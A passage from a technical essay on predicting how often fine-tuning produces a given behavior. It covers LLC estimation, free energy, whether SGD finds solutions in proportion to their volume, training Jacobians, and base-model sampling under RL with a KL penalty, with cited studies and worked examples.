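$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\text{average of } L_n(\theta) - L_n(\theta^*)\big].$$

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly high loss repels the sampler, and the theory gives β = 1/log n. The localization strength γ controls the pull toward θ*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that γ should be small enough for the sampler to cover the whole minimum but large enough to keep it from reaching neighboring ones.

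The one-weight examples show why this works. If the pull is negligible and the loss is w², the sampler draws w with density proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct LLC. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

A strong pull makes the estimate too low. In a bowl-shaped direction with curvature h, where the loss is hw²/2, the contribution to the estimate is

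$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. Directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) hardly count, even though they would count fully in the true LLC.

### Accuracy where the true value is available

LLC estimates can be tested on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived exact LLCs. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step in between. They compute the same functions as a single matrix, but many combinations of weights give each function. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that this comparison used the lowest LLC of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of the particular solution tested.

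For their own benchmark, they constructed solutions whose LLCs they could calculate exactly. Some have the lowest LLC possible, which makes them the most degenerate, while others are more typical. They tested five samplers, with 50,000 steps per estimate. Two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, performed best in networks with one million to 100 million weights. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and more often ranked solutions correctly by LLC. Plain SGLD came close to the true values only at step sizes where many of its runs failed numerically.

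The errors also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate for typical solutions but too low for the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high for typical solutions, and this bias was weaker or absent for the most degenerate ones. Either pattern exaggerates the difference between a simple solution and a complex one. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact answer for larger networks took too long.

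Deep linear networks are also an incomplete model of other networks, because their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that leave the set of solutions. In other networks it can be lower, as the loss w⁴ illustrates. The existing proofs that SGLD converges don't even cover deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the loss rises too steeply far from the solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland call SGLD's success on these networks an open theoretical problem.

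### Image classifiers and Pythia

The true LLC of an ordinary network is unknown, so researchers check whether estimates follow expected patterns. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most runs reached a training loss of zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLCs and better test accuracy. Training settings can therefore change a solution's complexity without changing its training loss. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing LLCs only between models that share most of their setup. Two solutions from fine-tuning the same base model would meet this condition.

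Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model. They compressed a model by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. This number increased linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training (R² of about 0.98), although the fits leave out some checkpoints.

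This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate to some extent even if they were barely related. The paper's derivation predicts that the number of *bits* per weight, not the number of values, should rise linearly with the LLC. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range, but the predicted number of bits is also too small. The estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, so for the largest model the formula's leading term would give about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, far less than any rounding scheme could use.

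Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be far from the true values and are sensitive to the sampler's settings. The theoretical value of β was too small for stable estimates, so they used nβ = 30 with γ = 300. With these settings, the formula for a bowl-shaped direction implies that a direction contributes less than half its proper amount if its curvature is below 10, which may be one reason the estimates are so low. Sampling runs of 100 to 200 steps may also have been too short. Even with runs of this length, one estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU.

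They also measured how much random noise each checkpoint could take before its loss rose by 0.5. When the noise was proportional to each weight, checkpoints with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less noise. The relationship was less clear when the noise had the same scale for every weight, probably because the weights change in size during training. Most of the searches for useful random changes also use the same noise scale for every weight.

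Estimating frequencies requires much more accurate LLC estimates than ranking the checkpoints of one model does. If two solutions have LLCs of about 300, a 1% error in one of them is 3 units. With 1,000 examples, that error changes the log odds between the solutions by 21 nats, enough to turn even odds into about a billion to one.

### Centering the prior on the pretrained weights

The standard estimator pulls the sampler toward the solution, so its result doesn't depend on how far the solution is from the pretrained weights θ0. Centering a Gaussian prior of scale σ on θ0 instead brings in the same distance penalty as for local volume, so a solution at distance r from θ0 has a free energy of about

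$$F \approx nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

plus a constant that depends on the shape of its region. The distance term doesn't grow with n, but it can outweigh large differences in LLC. At σ = 0.005 and with 1,000 examples, a solution at distance 1.1 would need an LLC lower by about 600 to compete with one at distance 1. Strictly, r should be the distance to the closest part of the solution's region, because training may have moved the weights farther than necessary along flat directions.

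Simply moving the estimator's pull from θ* to θ0 would not give the right answer. The sampler would drift back toward the base model, and the rise in loss would no longer measure the LLC of the solution. An experimenter can instead estimate λ in the usual way and add the distance term, which still leaves out the constant. Thermodynamic integration, the method that Scherlis and Belrose suggest for checking volumes, would give the whole free energy:

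$$F = \int_0^1 \mathrm{E}_\beta\big[nL_n(\theta)\big]\,d\beta.$$

At β = 0 the samples are random changes to the base model, and as β rises to 1 they fit the fine-tuning data increasingly well. The sampler is likely to stay near whichever solution it finds first. If it moved freely between solutions, she wouldn't need the free energy, because the fraction of samples at β = 1 that show the behavior would estimate its conditional frequency under a Bayesian version of "fit".

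Urdshals and colleagues caution that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It treats training examples as independent draws, which they consider reasonable for blocks of pretraining text but not for long sequences of tokens that follow a prompt.

### Free energy as a measure of adaptability

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, do measure from the pretrained weights. Their downstream free energy is

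$$F_{\text{down}}(\theta_0) = -\log \int_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 \le 1/\gamma} e^{-nK(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where K is the test loss on the fine-tuning task and n is the number of fine-tuning examples. It is low when many of the weights near θ0 do well on the new task. It thus resembles the negative logarithm of a solution density, except that it gives every network partial credit according to its loss instead of applying a cutoff.

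Calculating it requires the fine-tuning data, which developers may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore use a pretraining free energy, which depends only on the pretraining loss K⁰ and the pretraining LLC λ⁰. They prove that, if K¹ is the lowest fine-tuning test loss near θ0 and λ¹ the LLC on that task,

$$K^1 + \lambda^1\frac{\log n}{n} \;\le\; M K^0 + D + \lambda^0\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

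D is a constant, the same for every checkpoint, and M is the largest ratio of an example's probability in the fine-tuning data to its probability in the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the pretraining test loss, that λ¹ is no greater than λ⁰, and that M is finite. M is infinite if, for example, all the pretraining images show horses and all the fine-tuning images show cars.

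Even when these conditions hold, the result is only an upper bound, so the checkpoint with the lower bound may still have the higher downstream free energy. When M is large, which could easily happen when a language model is fine-tuned on narrow data, the bound depends almost entirely on the pretraining loss. In Yang and Park's experiments, the pretraining loss did not predict which models would generalize.

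Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet-18 on 64 classes of small images, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. They then fine-tuned each network for 100 steps, both on all 20 new classes with 480 training images per class, and on tasks with only five images from each of five classes, averaging the results over 100 such tasks. They compared accuracy with three measurements of the pretrained network: free energy; geometric complexity, which reflects how sharply the outputs change with the input; and neural collapse, which reflects how tightly the features cluster by class.

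| Measurement before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy, 20 classes | Correlation with accuracy, five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Networks with lower pretraining free energy did better after fine-tuning, and Munn and Wei report similar results with a different architecture and set of images. However, the experiments did not measure downstream free energy. The training settings may also affect both free energy and accuracy without one causing the other. Yang and Park's 278 pretrained models would be a harder test because they differ only in their random choices, so differences in training settings could not produce the correlation.

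Munn and Wei also note that their theory connects free energy to performance only when the fine-tuning is Bayesian, and that free energy remains difficult to calculate for models with tens of billions of weights. Rescaling the weights can change the free energy but not the LLC, though they expect this to matter less in networks with normalization layers or weight decay.

This measure gives each checkpoint a single number for how well it will adapt, so it can't show which of two behaviors fine-tuning will produce. To compare behaviors A and B, an experimenter could make two copies of a training set consistent with both behaviors, then add the same further inputs to each, labeled according to A in one copy and B in the other. The difference between the downstream free energies on the two sets would estimate the log odds between the behaviors from that checkpoint. This requires the downstream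 free energy itself, since the pretraining free energy is the same for both sets.

### Pretraining as an explicit prior

Pretraining can also determine the shape of the prior. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) continues training on the pretraining task, records how the weights move, and fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights. The Gaussian is wider in directions where the pretraining task constrains the weights less. The whole Gaussian is then widened by a constant factor, since good weights for the new task may lie outside the original spread, and used as the prior for fine-tuning. The new output layer, which was not pretrained, gets a plain Gaussian prior.

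The method was designed to improve accuracy on new tasks, but a prior of this kind could also serve as the distribution μ in a weight-space frequency. Random changes drawn from it would disturb the model's existing abilities less than equal noise on every weight, so the experimenter could test larger changes without breaking the model. She would still have to choose the widening factor, and a behavior's frequency could depend on that choice as it does on σ. A single Gaussian also covers only the region around one solution to the pretraining task.

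### What the exponent leaves out

The LLC does not measure the constant c in the volume law. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, but at any tolerance the first allows an interval ten times as long. Each direction with the shallower loss therefore adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the log-volume. In the example with solutions A and B, A's lower LLC gave it an advantage of 27.6 nats at a million examples. A would lose that whole advantage if its loss were 100 times as steep as B's in just twelve directions. Local volume at a fixed threshold includes the constant, but the current algorithm for measuring it has errors much larger than 27.6 nats.

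The LLC also doesn't measure how many separate regions produce a behavior. If 1,000 distinct regions produce it and each has the same free energy, their combined free energy is lower than that of a single region by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With 1,000 training examples, lowering the LLC by 1 would reduce the free energy by the same amount.

Finally, the LLC depends only on inputs that contribute to the loss. For example, a model might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained on data in which x₂ and the correct output are always zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁², so λ = 1/2. Networks that differ only in w₂ fit this data equally well but behave differently when x₂ is not zero.

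One can address this by replacing the loss with a measure of behavior, such as the average KL divergence between the outputs of θ* and those of the altered network on the chosen inputs E. The volume law holds for any non-negative cost that is smooth enough (analytic), so this cost has an LLC too. The divergence is zero at θ*, so θ* is always a minimum of the new cost. Scherlis and Belrose use KL for their local volumes partly because this lets them study networks that have not reached a minimum of the loss. In the example, adding inputs where x₂ is not zero makes the cost behave like w₁² + w₂² near the solution, and the LLC rises from 1/2 to 1.

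An LLC of this kind describes networks that closely match θ* on E, which is a narrower condition than showing a yes-or-no behavior. Suppose w₂ can range from −1 to 3 and the behavior is giving a positive answer when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Three quarters of the valley shows the behavior, but that part and the rest both have λ = 1/2, so the 3-to-1 odds appear only in the constant c. Comparing exponents can reveal which behavior is more common only if the behaviors come from solutions with different geometry. This might be true of the rival rules in the ambiguous group-multiplication experiment discussed below, which measured LLCs.

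## Does gradient descent find solutions in proportion to their volume?

Local volume and the LLC describe sets of weights, but a developer wants to know what training will produce. These measurements predict run frequencies only if training ends in each set of weights about as often as its volume implies. This is the volume hypothesis. For a behavior A and a reference distribution μ over weights, it can be written as

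$$F_{\text{run}}(A) \approx P_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[A \mid \text{fit}\big] = \frac{\mu(A \text{ and fit})}{\mu(\text{fit})}.$$

The right-hand side is A's conditional frequency in weight space. If the two sides differ greatly, even a perfect measurement of volume won't predict what training does.

Pakman and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which networks with low test error occupy a large part of the volume of weights with zero training error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one random batch at a time, is then more likely to land on a network that generalizes. They note that how well a network generalizes depends on the test as well as the training set. If the training set is ambiguous, two rules can each generalize perfectly on a different test. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary test accuracy, so it bears only indirectly on behaviors that the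 training data do not determine.

### Early comparisons with Bayesian sampling

The noise from random batches is one reason to expect SGD to sample solutions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) points out that if this noise were equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space, SGD would act like the Langevin sampler used to estimate the LLC. At the right noise level, its probability of ending in each minimum would then be proportional to that minimum's Bayesian evidence, which is e^(−F) for a region with free energy F. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) showed that SGD with a constant learning rate first moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it, and that suitable settings make this bouncing approximate a Bayesian posterior. This analysis concerns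 the neighborhood of one optimum, so it doesn't determine which optimum a run reaches.

Mingard and colleagues tested this hypothesis by estimating, for each function f, the share of SGD runs that ended in f and the Bayesian probability of f given zero training error. The two correlated closely, and most SGD runs ended in one of the few functions with high Bayesian probability. They concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler "to first order" and is not the main source of a network's inductive bias. Pakman and colleagues object that this argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks.

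Individual comparisons can also have large errors even when the correlation is close. Suppose the Bayesian probabilities of a set of functions are spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, and each typically differs by a factor of ten from the probability that SGD finds that function. The correlation between the logarithms of the two probabilities would still be about 0.985. Yet if two behaviors were equally common under SGD, their Bayesian estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

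### Drawing weights until they fit

Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, tested it by drawing networks at random until one fit the training data, a procedure they called Guess and Check. They reported that these networks, found without gradient descent, generalized no worse than trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used the same procedure and found that the random networks did generalize worse. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized the networks and normalized the loss. Using wider networks improved the results of SGD but not those of random draws.

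The method is limited to very small training sets. A random function matches n yes-or-no labels with probability 1/2^n. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, for which this probability is about one in 4.3 billion. With ten classes instead of two, it would be one in 10^32. With only a few examples, random networks can be even less likely than random functions to match the labels, because many of them give the same answer to every input.

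Studies that estimated volumes indirectly were able to use more data, and they supported the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the Wang–Landau algorithm to a small network that classified points on a spiral. The most common test accuracy among weights with zero training error was very high, and it was higher still for deeper networks. Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation methods from molecular dynamics on a range of classification and regression tasks. As Pakman and colleagues report, the typical network with low training loss often generalized at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, although in one example this advantage disappeared in wide networks.

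### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues suspected that these studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. To test this, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. They trained these networks on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Their base network has one convolutional layer with six filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, for 75,958 weights. A deeper network adds a second convolutional layer (76,282 weights), and a wider one has 128 hidden units (151,862 weights).

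For each case, they estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. Randomly drawing a network from those with no training errors would almost always give the most common test accuracy among them. The table shows how many percentage points higher SGD's test accuracy was, with the accuracies for random drawing and SGD in brackets.

| Images and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
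|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 27.4 (28.5, 55.9) | 11.7 (66.6, 78.3) | 6.7 (75.0, 81.7) |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 (29.5, 46.2) | 6.5 (70.5, 77.0) | 7.1 (72.9, 80.0) |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 (30.9, 58.0) | 14.9 (68.7, 83.6) | 10.2 (77.1, 87.3) |
| Clothing, base | 24.6 (31.7, 56.3) | 7.3 (62.1, 69.4) | 8.4 (67.3, 75.7) |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 (32.4, 49.9) | 6.1 (61.5, 67.6) | 6.8 (65.6, 72.4) |
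| Clothing, wider | 25.6 (33.4, 59.0) | 14.9 (62.0, 76.9) | 11.7 (68.1, 79.8) |

SGD's advantage over random drawing shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in three cases and grew by about a point or less in the other three, which is well within the variation between SGD runs. Gradient descent on the whole training set, which has no batch noise, beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on batch noise, which the 2017 sampling arguments relied on.

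Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters increasingly as data accumulate. But predicting frequencies requires knowing how rare SGD's solutions are among the networks that fit the training data, and this depends on more than the gap between SGD's test accuracy and the most common accuracy. The number of fitting networks falls off steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more data. If the logarithm of this number follows a parabola, the rarity of SGD's solutions depends on the curvature times the square of the gap. For the base network on digits, the squared gap fell by a factor of 17 between 30 and 600 images. If the curvature rose by more than that, SGD's solutions became rarer even though the gap shrank. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because each estimate covers only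 about ten points of test accuracy, and many of SGD's results lie outside that range. Extending the range would take a lot of computing time, since one of the estimates already took 645 hours.

A recent theorem also suggests that random drawing needs a lot of data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks with ReLU activations and continuous weights, drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error rate on new inputs of at most about

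$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The small network can be built into the large one in a huge number of ways, and the volume of all these copies far exceeds the volume of fitting networks that generalize badly. For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about nine million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 2 explains the data, the bound starts to be informative at around 200,000 examples, ignoring the omitted factors.

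The theorem covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If two rules agree on all such inputs, it gives no guarantee about which one a random network will follow on other inputs. The counting argument suggests that a rule that a smaller network can implement has more volume, but Madhow and Wang do not analyze whether gradient descent finds rules in proportion to their volume.

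### A correction for what SGD can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a correction based on how easily training can move around in weight space. They model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material, where narrow passages slow the spread. In ordinary diffusion, distance from the start grows with the square root of time. In their model, it grows as

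$$t^{\,d_s/(2\lambda)},$$

where λ is the LLC and d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the volume that SGD has actually visited grows. This gives a diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale at which one measures the movement. In a region where D is constant, SGD settles into a distribution with density

$$p_{\text{SGD}}(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/D},$$

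where L is the average training loss. A Bayesian learner with n examples would instead weight the prior by e^(−nL). The correction is therefore to raise SGD's density to the power nD and multiply it by the prior. In effect, SGD concentrates on low loss as though it had 1/D examples instead of n, and this number changes from region to region with the LLC.

They tested the correction on many identical small networks trained to separate two crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler ended in each. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the Bayesian sampler did, but after the correction the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. However, they chose ξ, the correction's one adjustable number, by checking which values best matched the SGD results. With only a handful of clusters to match, the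 close agreement is weak evidence for the correction. The theory also doesn't fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

Their measurements of larger networks show how slow the movement can be. For a language model with a million weights, the exponent was 0.33, so doubling the distance from the start would take about eight times as long. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the exponent was 0.004, so it would take about 2^250 times as long. A run that has practically stopped spreading may have reached a local steady state, but it has not sampled distant regions in proportion to their volume. Its starting weights and early steps determine which region it ends in.

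The length of training can matter for the same reason. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies small networks that first memorize modular addition and only much later learn to generalize. The generalizing solution has the lower LLC, so a Bayesian learner with enough data would favor it, but the optimizer's dynamics determine when training reaches it. An experimenter who stopped every run before then would measure a run frequency of zero for a solution that has most of the volume.

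### Where runs start and where they end

The volumes discussed so far are of end points, meaning weights that fit the data and show the behavior. One can also measure the volume of starting points from which training leads to the behavior. If the starting weights are random, this volume, averaged over data order, equals the run frequency by definition, whether or not the volume hypothesis holds.

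A behavior's run frequency can differ greatly from its share of the volume that fits the data. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. The weights that fit the data are those between 2 and 3, which show behavior A, and those between 8 and 8.1, which don't. The loss peaks at 4 and slopes down from there to each of these intervals. A's interval makes up 91% of the fitting volume, but only the runs that start below 4 end there, so A's run frequency is 40%.

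Measuring the volume of starting points directly would take a full training run for each point tested. A possible shortcut is the training Jacobian, which Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, developed to study the geometry of training. It is a matrix J that records how each final weight would change if one slightly changed each initial weight. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … give the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small differences between starting points. Belrose and Scherlis don't use J to estimate frequencies, but it implies a conversion between the two volumes. If R is a small region around the final weights, the starting points that lead to R have volume

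$$V_{\text{start}}(R) \approx \frac{V(R)}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_N}.$$

They computed J for a network of 4,810 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1. Another 500 or so were larger, some by orders of magnitude, and about 750 were smaller. Directions with a singular value of 1 have no effect in the formula, but the others can have an enormous one. If training stretched differences tenfold in 500 directions and left the rest unchanged, the end points would fill 10^500 times the volume of the starting points.

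The formula works only while training responds linearly to changes in the starting weights. Along one of the 3,000 neutral directions, the response stayed linear for changes of up to 1,000 units. Along the most stretched direction, it stopped being linear somewhere between 0.1 and 1 unit. The formula also fails when a singular value is zero, because many starting points then lead to the same result. J is also hard to store because it has N² entries. At four bytes each, they would take about 6 gigabytes for a shift adapter with 40,000 parameters but 340 terabytes for a LoRA with 9.2 million.

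Moving the final weights along the neutral directions barely changed the network's predictions on ordinary test digits, but it did change them on random noise and on digits with inverted colors. Training leaves the weights at their starting values along these directions because moving along them doesn't affect the training loss. Those values are random in networks trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they come from the pretrained model and are the same in every run.

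### Fine-tuning from a single starting point

When every run starts from θ0, the distribution of starting points shrinks to a single point, and only the data order and any new or adapter weights can vary. How much this matters depends on how far training moves. If the weights change little enough, the network's output is nearly linear in the change:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

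With a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent then moves the weights along a combination of the gradients for the training examples. These gradients don't change during training, so full training with a small learning rate ends at the fitting solution closest to θ0. For a single output, its prediction on a new input x is

$$f(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\,(y - f_0),$$

where y holds the training labels and f₀ the pretrained model's outputs on the training inputs. The matrix K, called the kernel, contains the dot product of the gradients for every pair of training examples, and k(x) contains the same products between x and each example. Nothing in this formula depends on the seed. Except in borderline cases, the run frequency of any behavior is therefore 0 or 1.

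The volume of solutions can still be divided between behaviors. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and learns from one example with inputs (1, 2) and output 5. All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example, and gradient descent reaches the closest ones to the start, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Every run therefore gives a positive answer to the input (1, 0). Among random Gaussian weights with mean zero that fit the example, 87% give a positive answer when the standard deviation is 1, and 59% do when it is 5.

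In this example, the behavior with the larger volume is also the more common one, but its share of the volume differs from its frequency. The same is true whenever the model is linear and a single linear threshold defines the behavior, because the weights that fit the data are then spread evenly around the closest solution. This may not hold for more complicated behaviors.

LoRA brings back some randomness. While B is near zero, an input x affects training through Ax, whose squared length varies between seeds with a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), or 141% at rank 1, 50% at rank 8 and 18% at rank 64. In the nearly linear regime, higher-rank adapters should therefore give run frequencies closer to 0 or 1, although averaging over many layers would also reduce the variation at low rank.

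Fine-tuning that changes the model's internal features is harder to analyze, but its outcome need not be more random. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* solves a simple model, the diagonal linear network, in which each feature's coefficient β_i is a difference of products of weights. Training again reaches a single solution, the one with the smallest penalty Q among those that fit the data. The scale of the initial weights determines Q.

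| Regime | Penalty Q |
|---|---|
| Features fixed, result depends on pretraining | sum of β_i² / \|β_i from pretraining\| |
| Features fixed, result independent of pretraining | sum of β_i² |
| Features change, result independent of pretraining | sum of \|β_i\| |

In an intermediate regime, the features change but the result still depends on pretraining. To see what the first penalty does with ambiguous data, suppose two features always agree during fine-tuning, and pretraining gave the first a coefficient four times as large as the second's. The data determine only the sum of the new coefficients, and minimizing the penalty puts 80% of that sum on the first feature. Each fine-tuned model therefore relies on the first feature for 80% of the total, but when the features later conflict, 100% of runs follow it.

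Experiments on ResNet-18 suggest that real fine-tuning can fall in the intermediate regime. The experimenters pretrained networks on 98 classes of small images and then fine-tuned them on the remaining two, using 50 random choices of the two classes. After they rescaled the weights as the theory recommends, fine-tuning compressed the final layer's representation while keeping it aligned with the pretrained one. Because the features changed, the linear formula is at best an approximation for these networks.

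The evidence from language models is mixed. Most of Yang and Park's pretrained models either generalized with nearly every fine-tuning seed or failed with nearly every one, as the linear account predicts. The BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned varied too much between seeds for the linear account to apply.

### Whether fine-tuned models share a basin

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models in varying proportions can show whether different seeds lead to different kinds of solution. If the loss stays low at every proportion, the models are linearly connected and are said to share a basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task often lay in different basins, and that copies in the same basin generalized in similar ways to unfamiliar inputs. Copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer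 and on more data, did not split up in this way. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) also found that fine-tuning from later pretraining checkpoints was more likely to give connected models, though it tested only one pair of models per experiment.

This suggests that longer pretraining makes the outcome of fine-tuning more predictable, at least for models of that size. It also affects which volumes are worth measuring. If all runs stay in one basin, the volume of solutions outside it has no effect on the run frequency. If runs split between basins, the run frequency depends on how many seeds lead to each basin, which the basins' volumes don't determine.

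Models that share a basin can still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Within a basin, one can estimate the frequency of a behavior from how far the runs lie from its threshold. If their scores follow a normal distribution with mean m above the threshold and standard deviation s, then

$$F_{\text{run}} = \Phi(m/s).$$

The behavior appears in 98% of runs when m is twice s, and in 69% when m is half of s. We can roughly estimate m and s from a few fine-tuning runs, but not from the volume of the basin.

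## Sampling the base model as a stand-in for the prior

The least compute-intensive way to estimate a behavior's frequency is to sample many outputs from the base model for each prompt in a set and count how many show the behavior. If none of 10,000 independent outputs shows it, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03% on its frequency in the base model. Outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger if there are only a few prompts.

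The implications of this count for fine-tuning depend on how training changes the model's probabilities. The theory is simplest for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why the ratios might survive training

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. For one prompt, training then tries to maximize

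$$J(\pi) = \mathrm{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0),$$

where p₀ is the base model's distribution over outputs, π is the trained model's, r(y) is the reward for output y, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise J, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

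$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Bayesian update that Korbak and Perez describe. Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model.

Suppose behavior A appears in 1% of the base model's outputs, and outputs with A earn 1 more unit of reward than outputs without it. The odds of A start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by e^(1/β).

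| β | Odds after training | Share of outputs with A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 to 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 to 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 220 to 1 | 99.6% |

If A has no reward advantage, its share stays at 1% for every β. This case applies to an ambiguous training set, and it is the main argument for treating the base-model frequency as a prior.

Even without a penalty, RL can stay close to the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) consider a reward that is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for all others. They prove that policy gradient, a standard type of RL, converges under certain conditions to the fully rewarded distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If the model can represent any distribution, that distribution is the base model's with the unacceptable outputs removed.

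In one of their tasks, a small network classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct output for an even one. Suppose the pretrained network, shown a 4, outputs "4" with probability 60%, "8" with 15%, and an odd digit otherwise. The solution closest to the pretrained network outputs "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20%, keeping the same 4-to-1 ratio.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. RL matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on answers written in advance, while changing the model's outputs less. On the science task, two methods that learn from the model's own outputs changed its outputs less than two that learn from a fixed set of answers, whether or not the methods also learned from wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward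 whatever its training answers contain, so base-model frequencies should be a better guide to RL than to supervised fine-tuning.

### When the model can't tell which answers are right

The theorem assumes that the model can reach full reward and that the possible policies form a convex set, so any mixture of two policies is also possible. Real networks may violate either condition, which can greatly change the prediction.

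Suppose 1% of the base model's answers use method A. Half of those answers are correct, compared with a quarter of the rest, and β is 0.1. If training can raise the probability of only the correct answers, A's odds are multiplied by the average of e^(r/β) over answers that use A, divided by its average over the rest. That ratio is about 2, so A's share rises to 2%. But a model often can't predict whether an answer will be correct. If training can change only how often the model uses A, the relevant rewards are the average accuracies, 0.5 and 0.25. A's odds are then multiplied by e^(0.25/0.1), or about 12, and its share rises to 11%. Lowering β to 0.01 barely changes the first result but raises A's share to nearly 100% in the second case.

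Even an experimenter who knows the reward function exactly therefore can't predict the result from the base-model frequency alone. They also need to know which distinctions training can teach the model to make.

### What pass@k shows about amplification

If RL mostly reweights existing outputs, a trained model should rarely solve problems that the base model never solves. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, one samples n answers, counts the c correct ones, and uses the unbiased estimate

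$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

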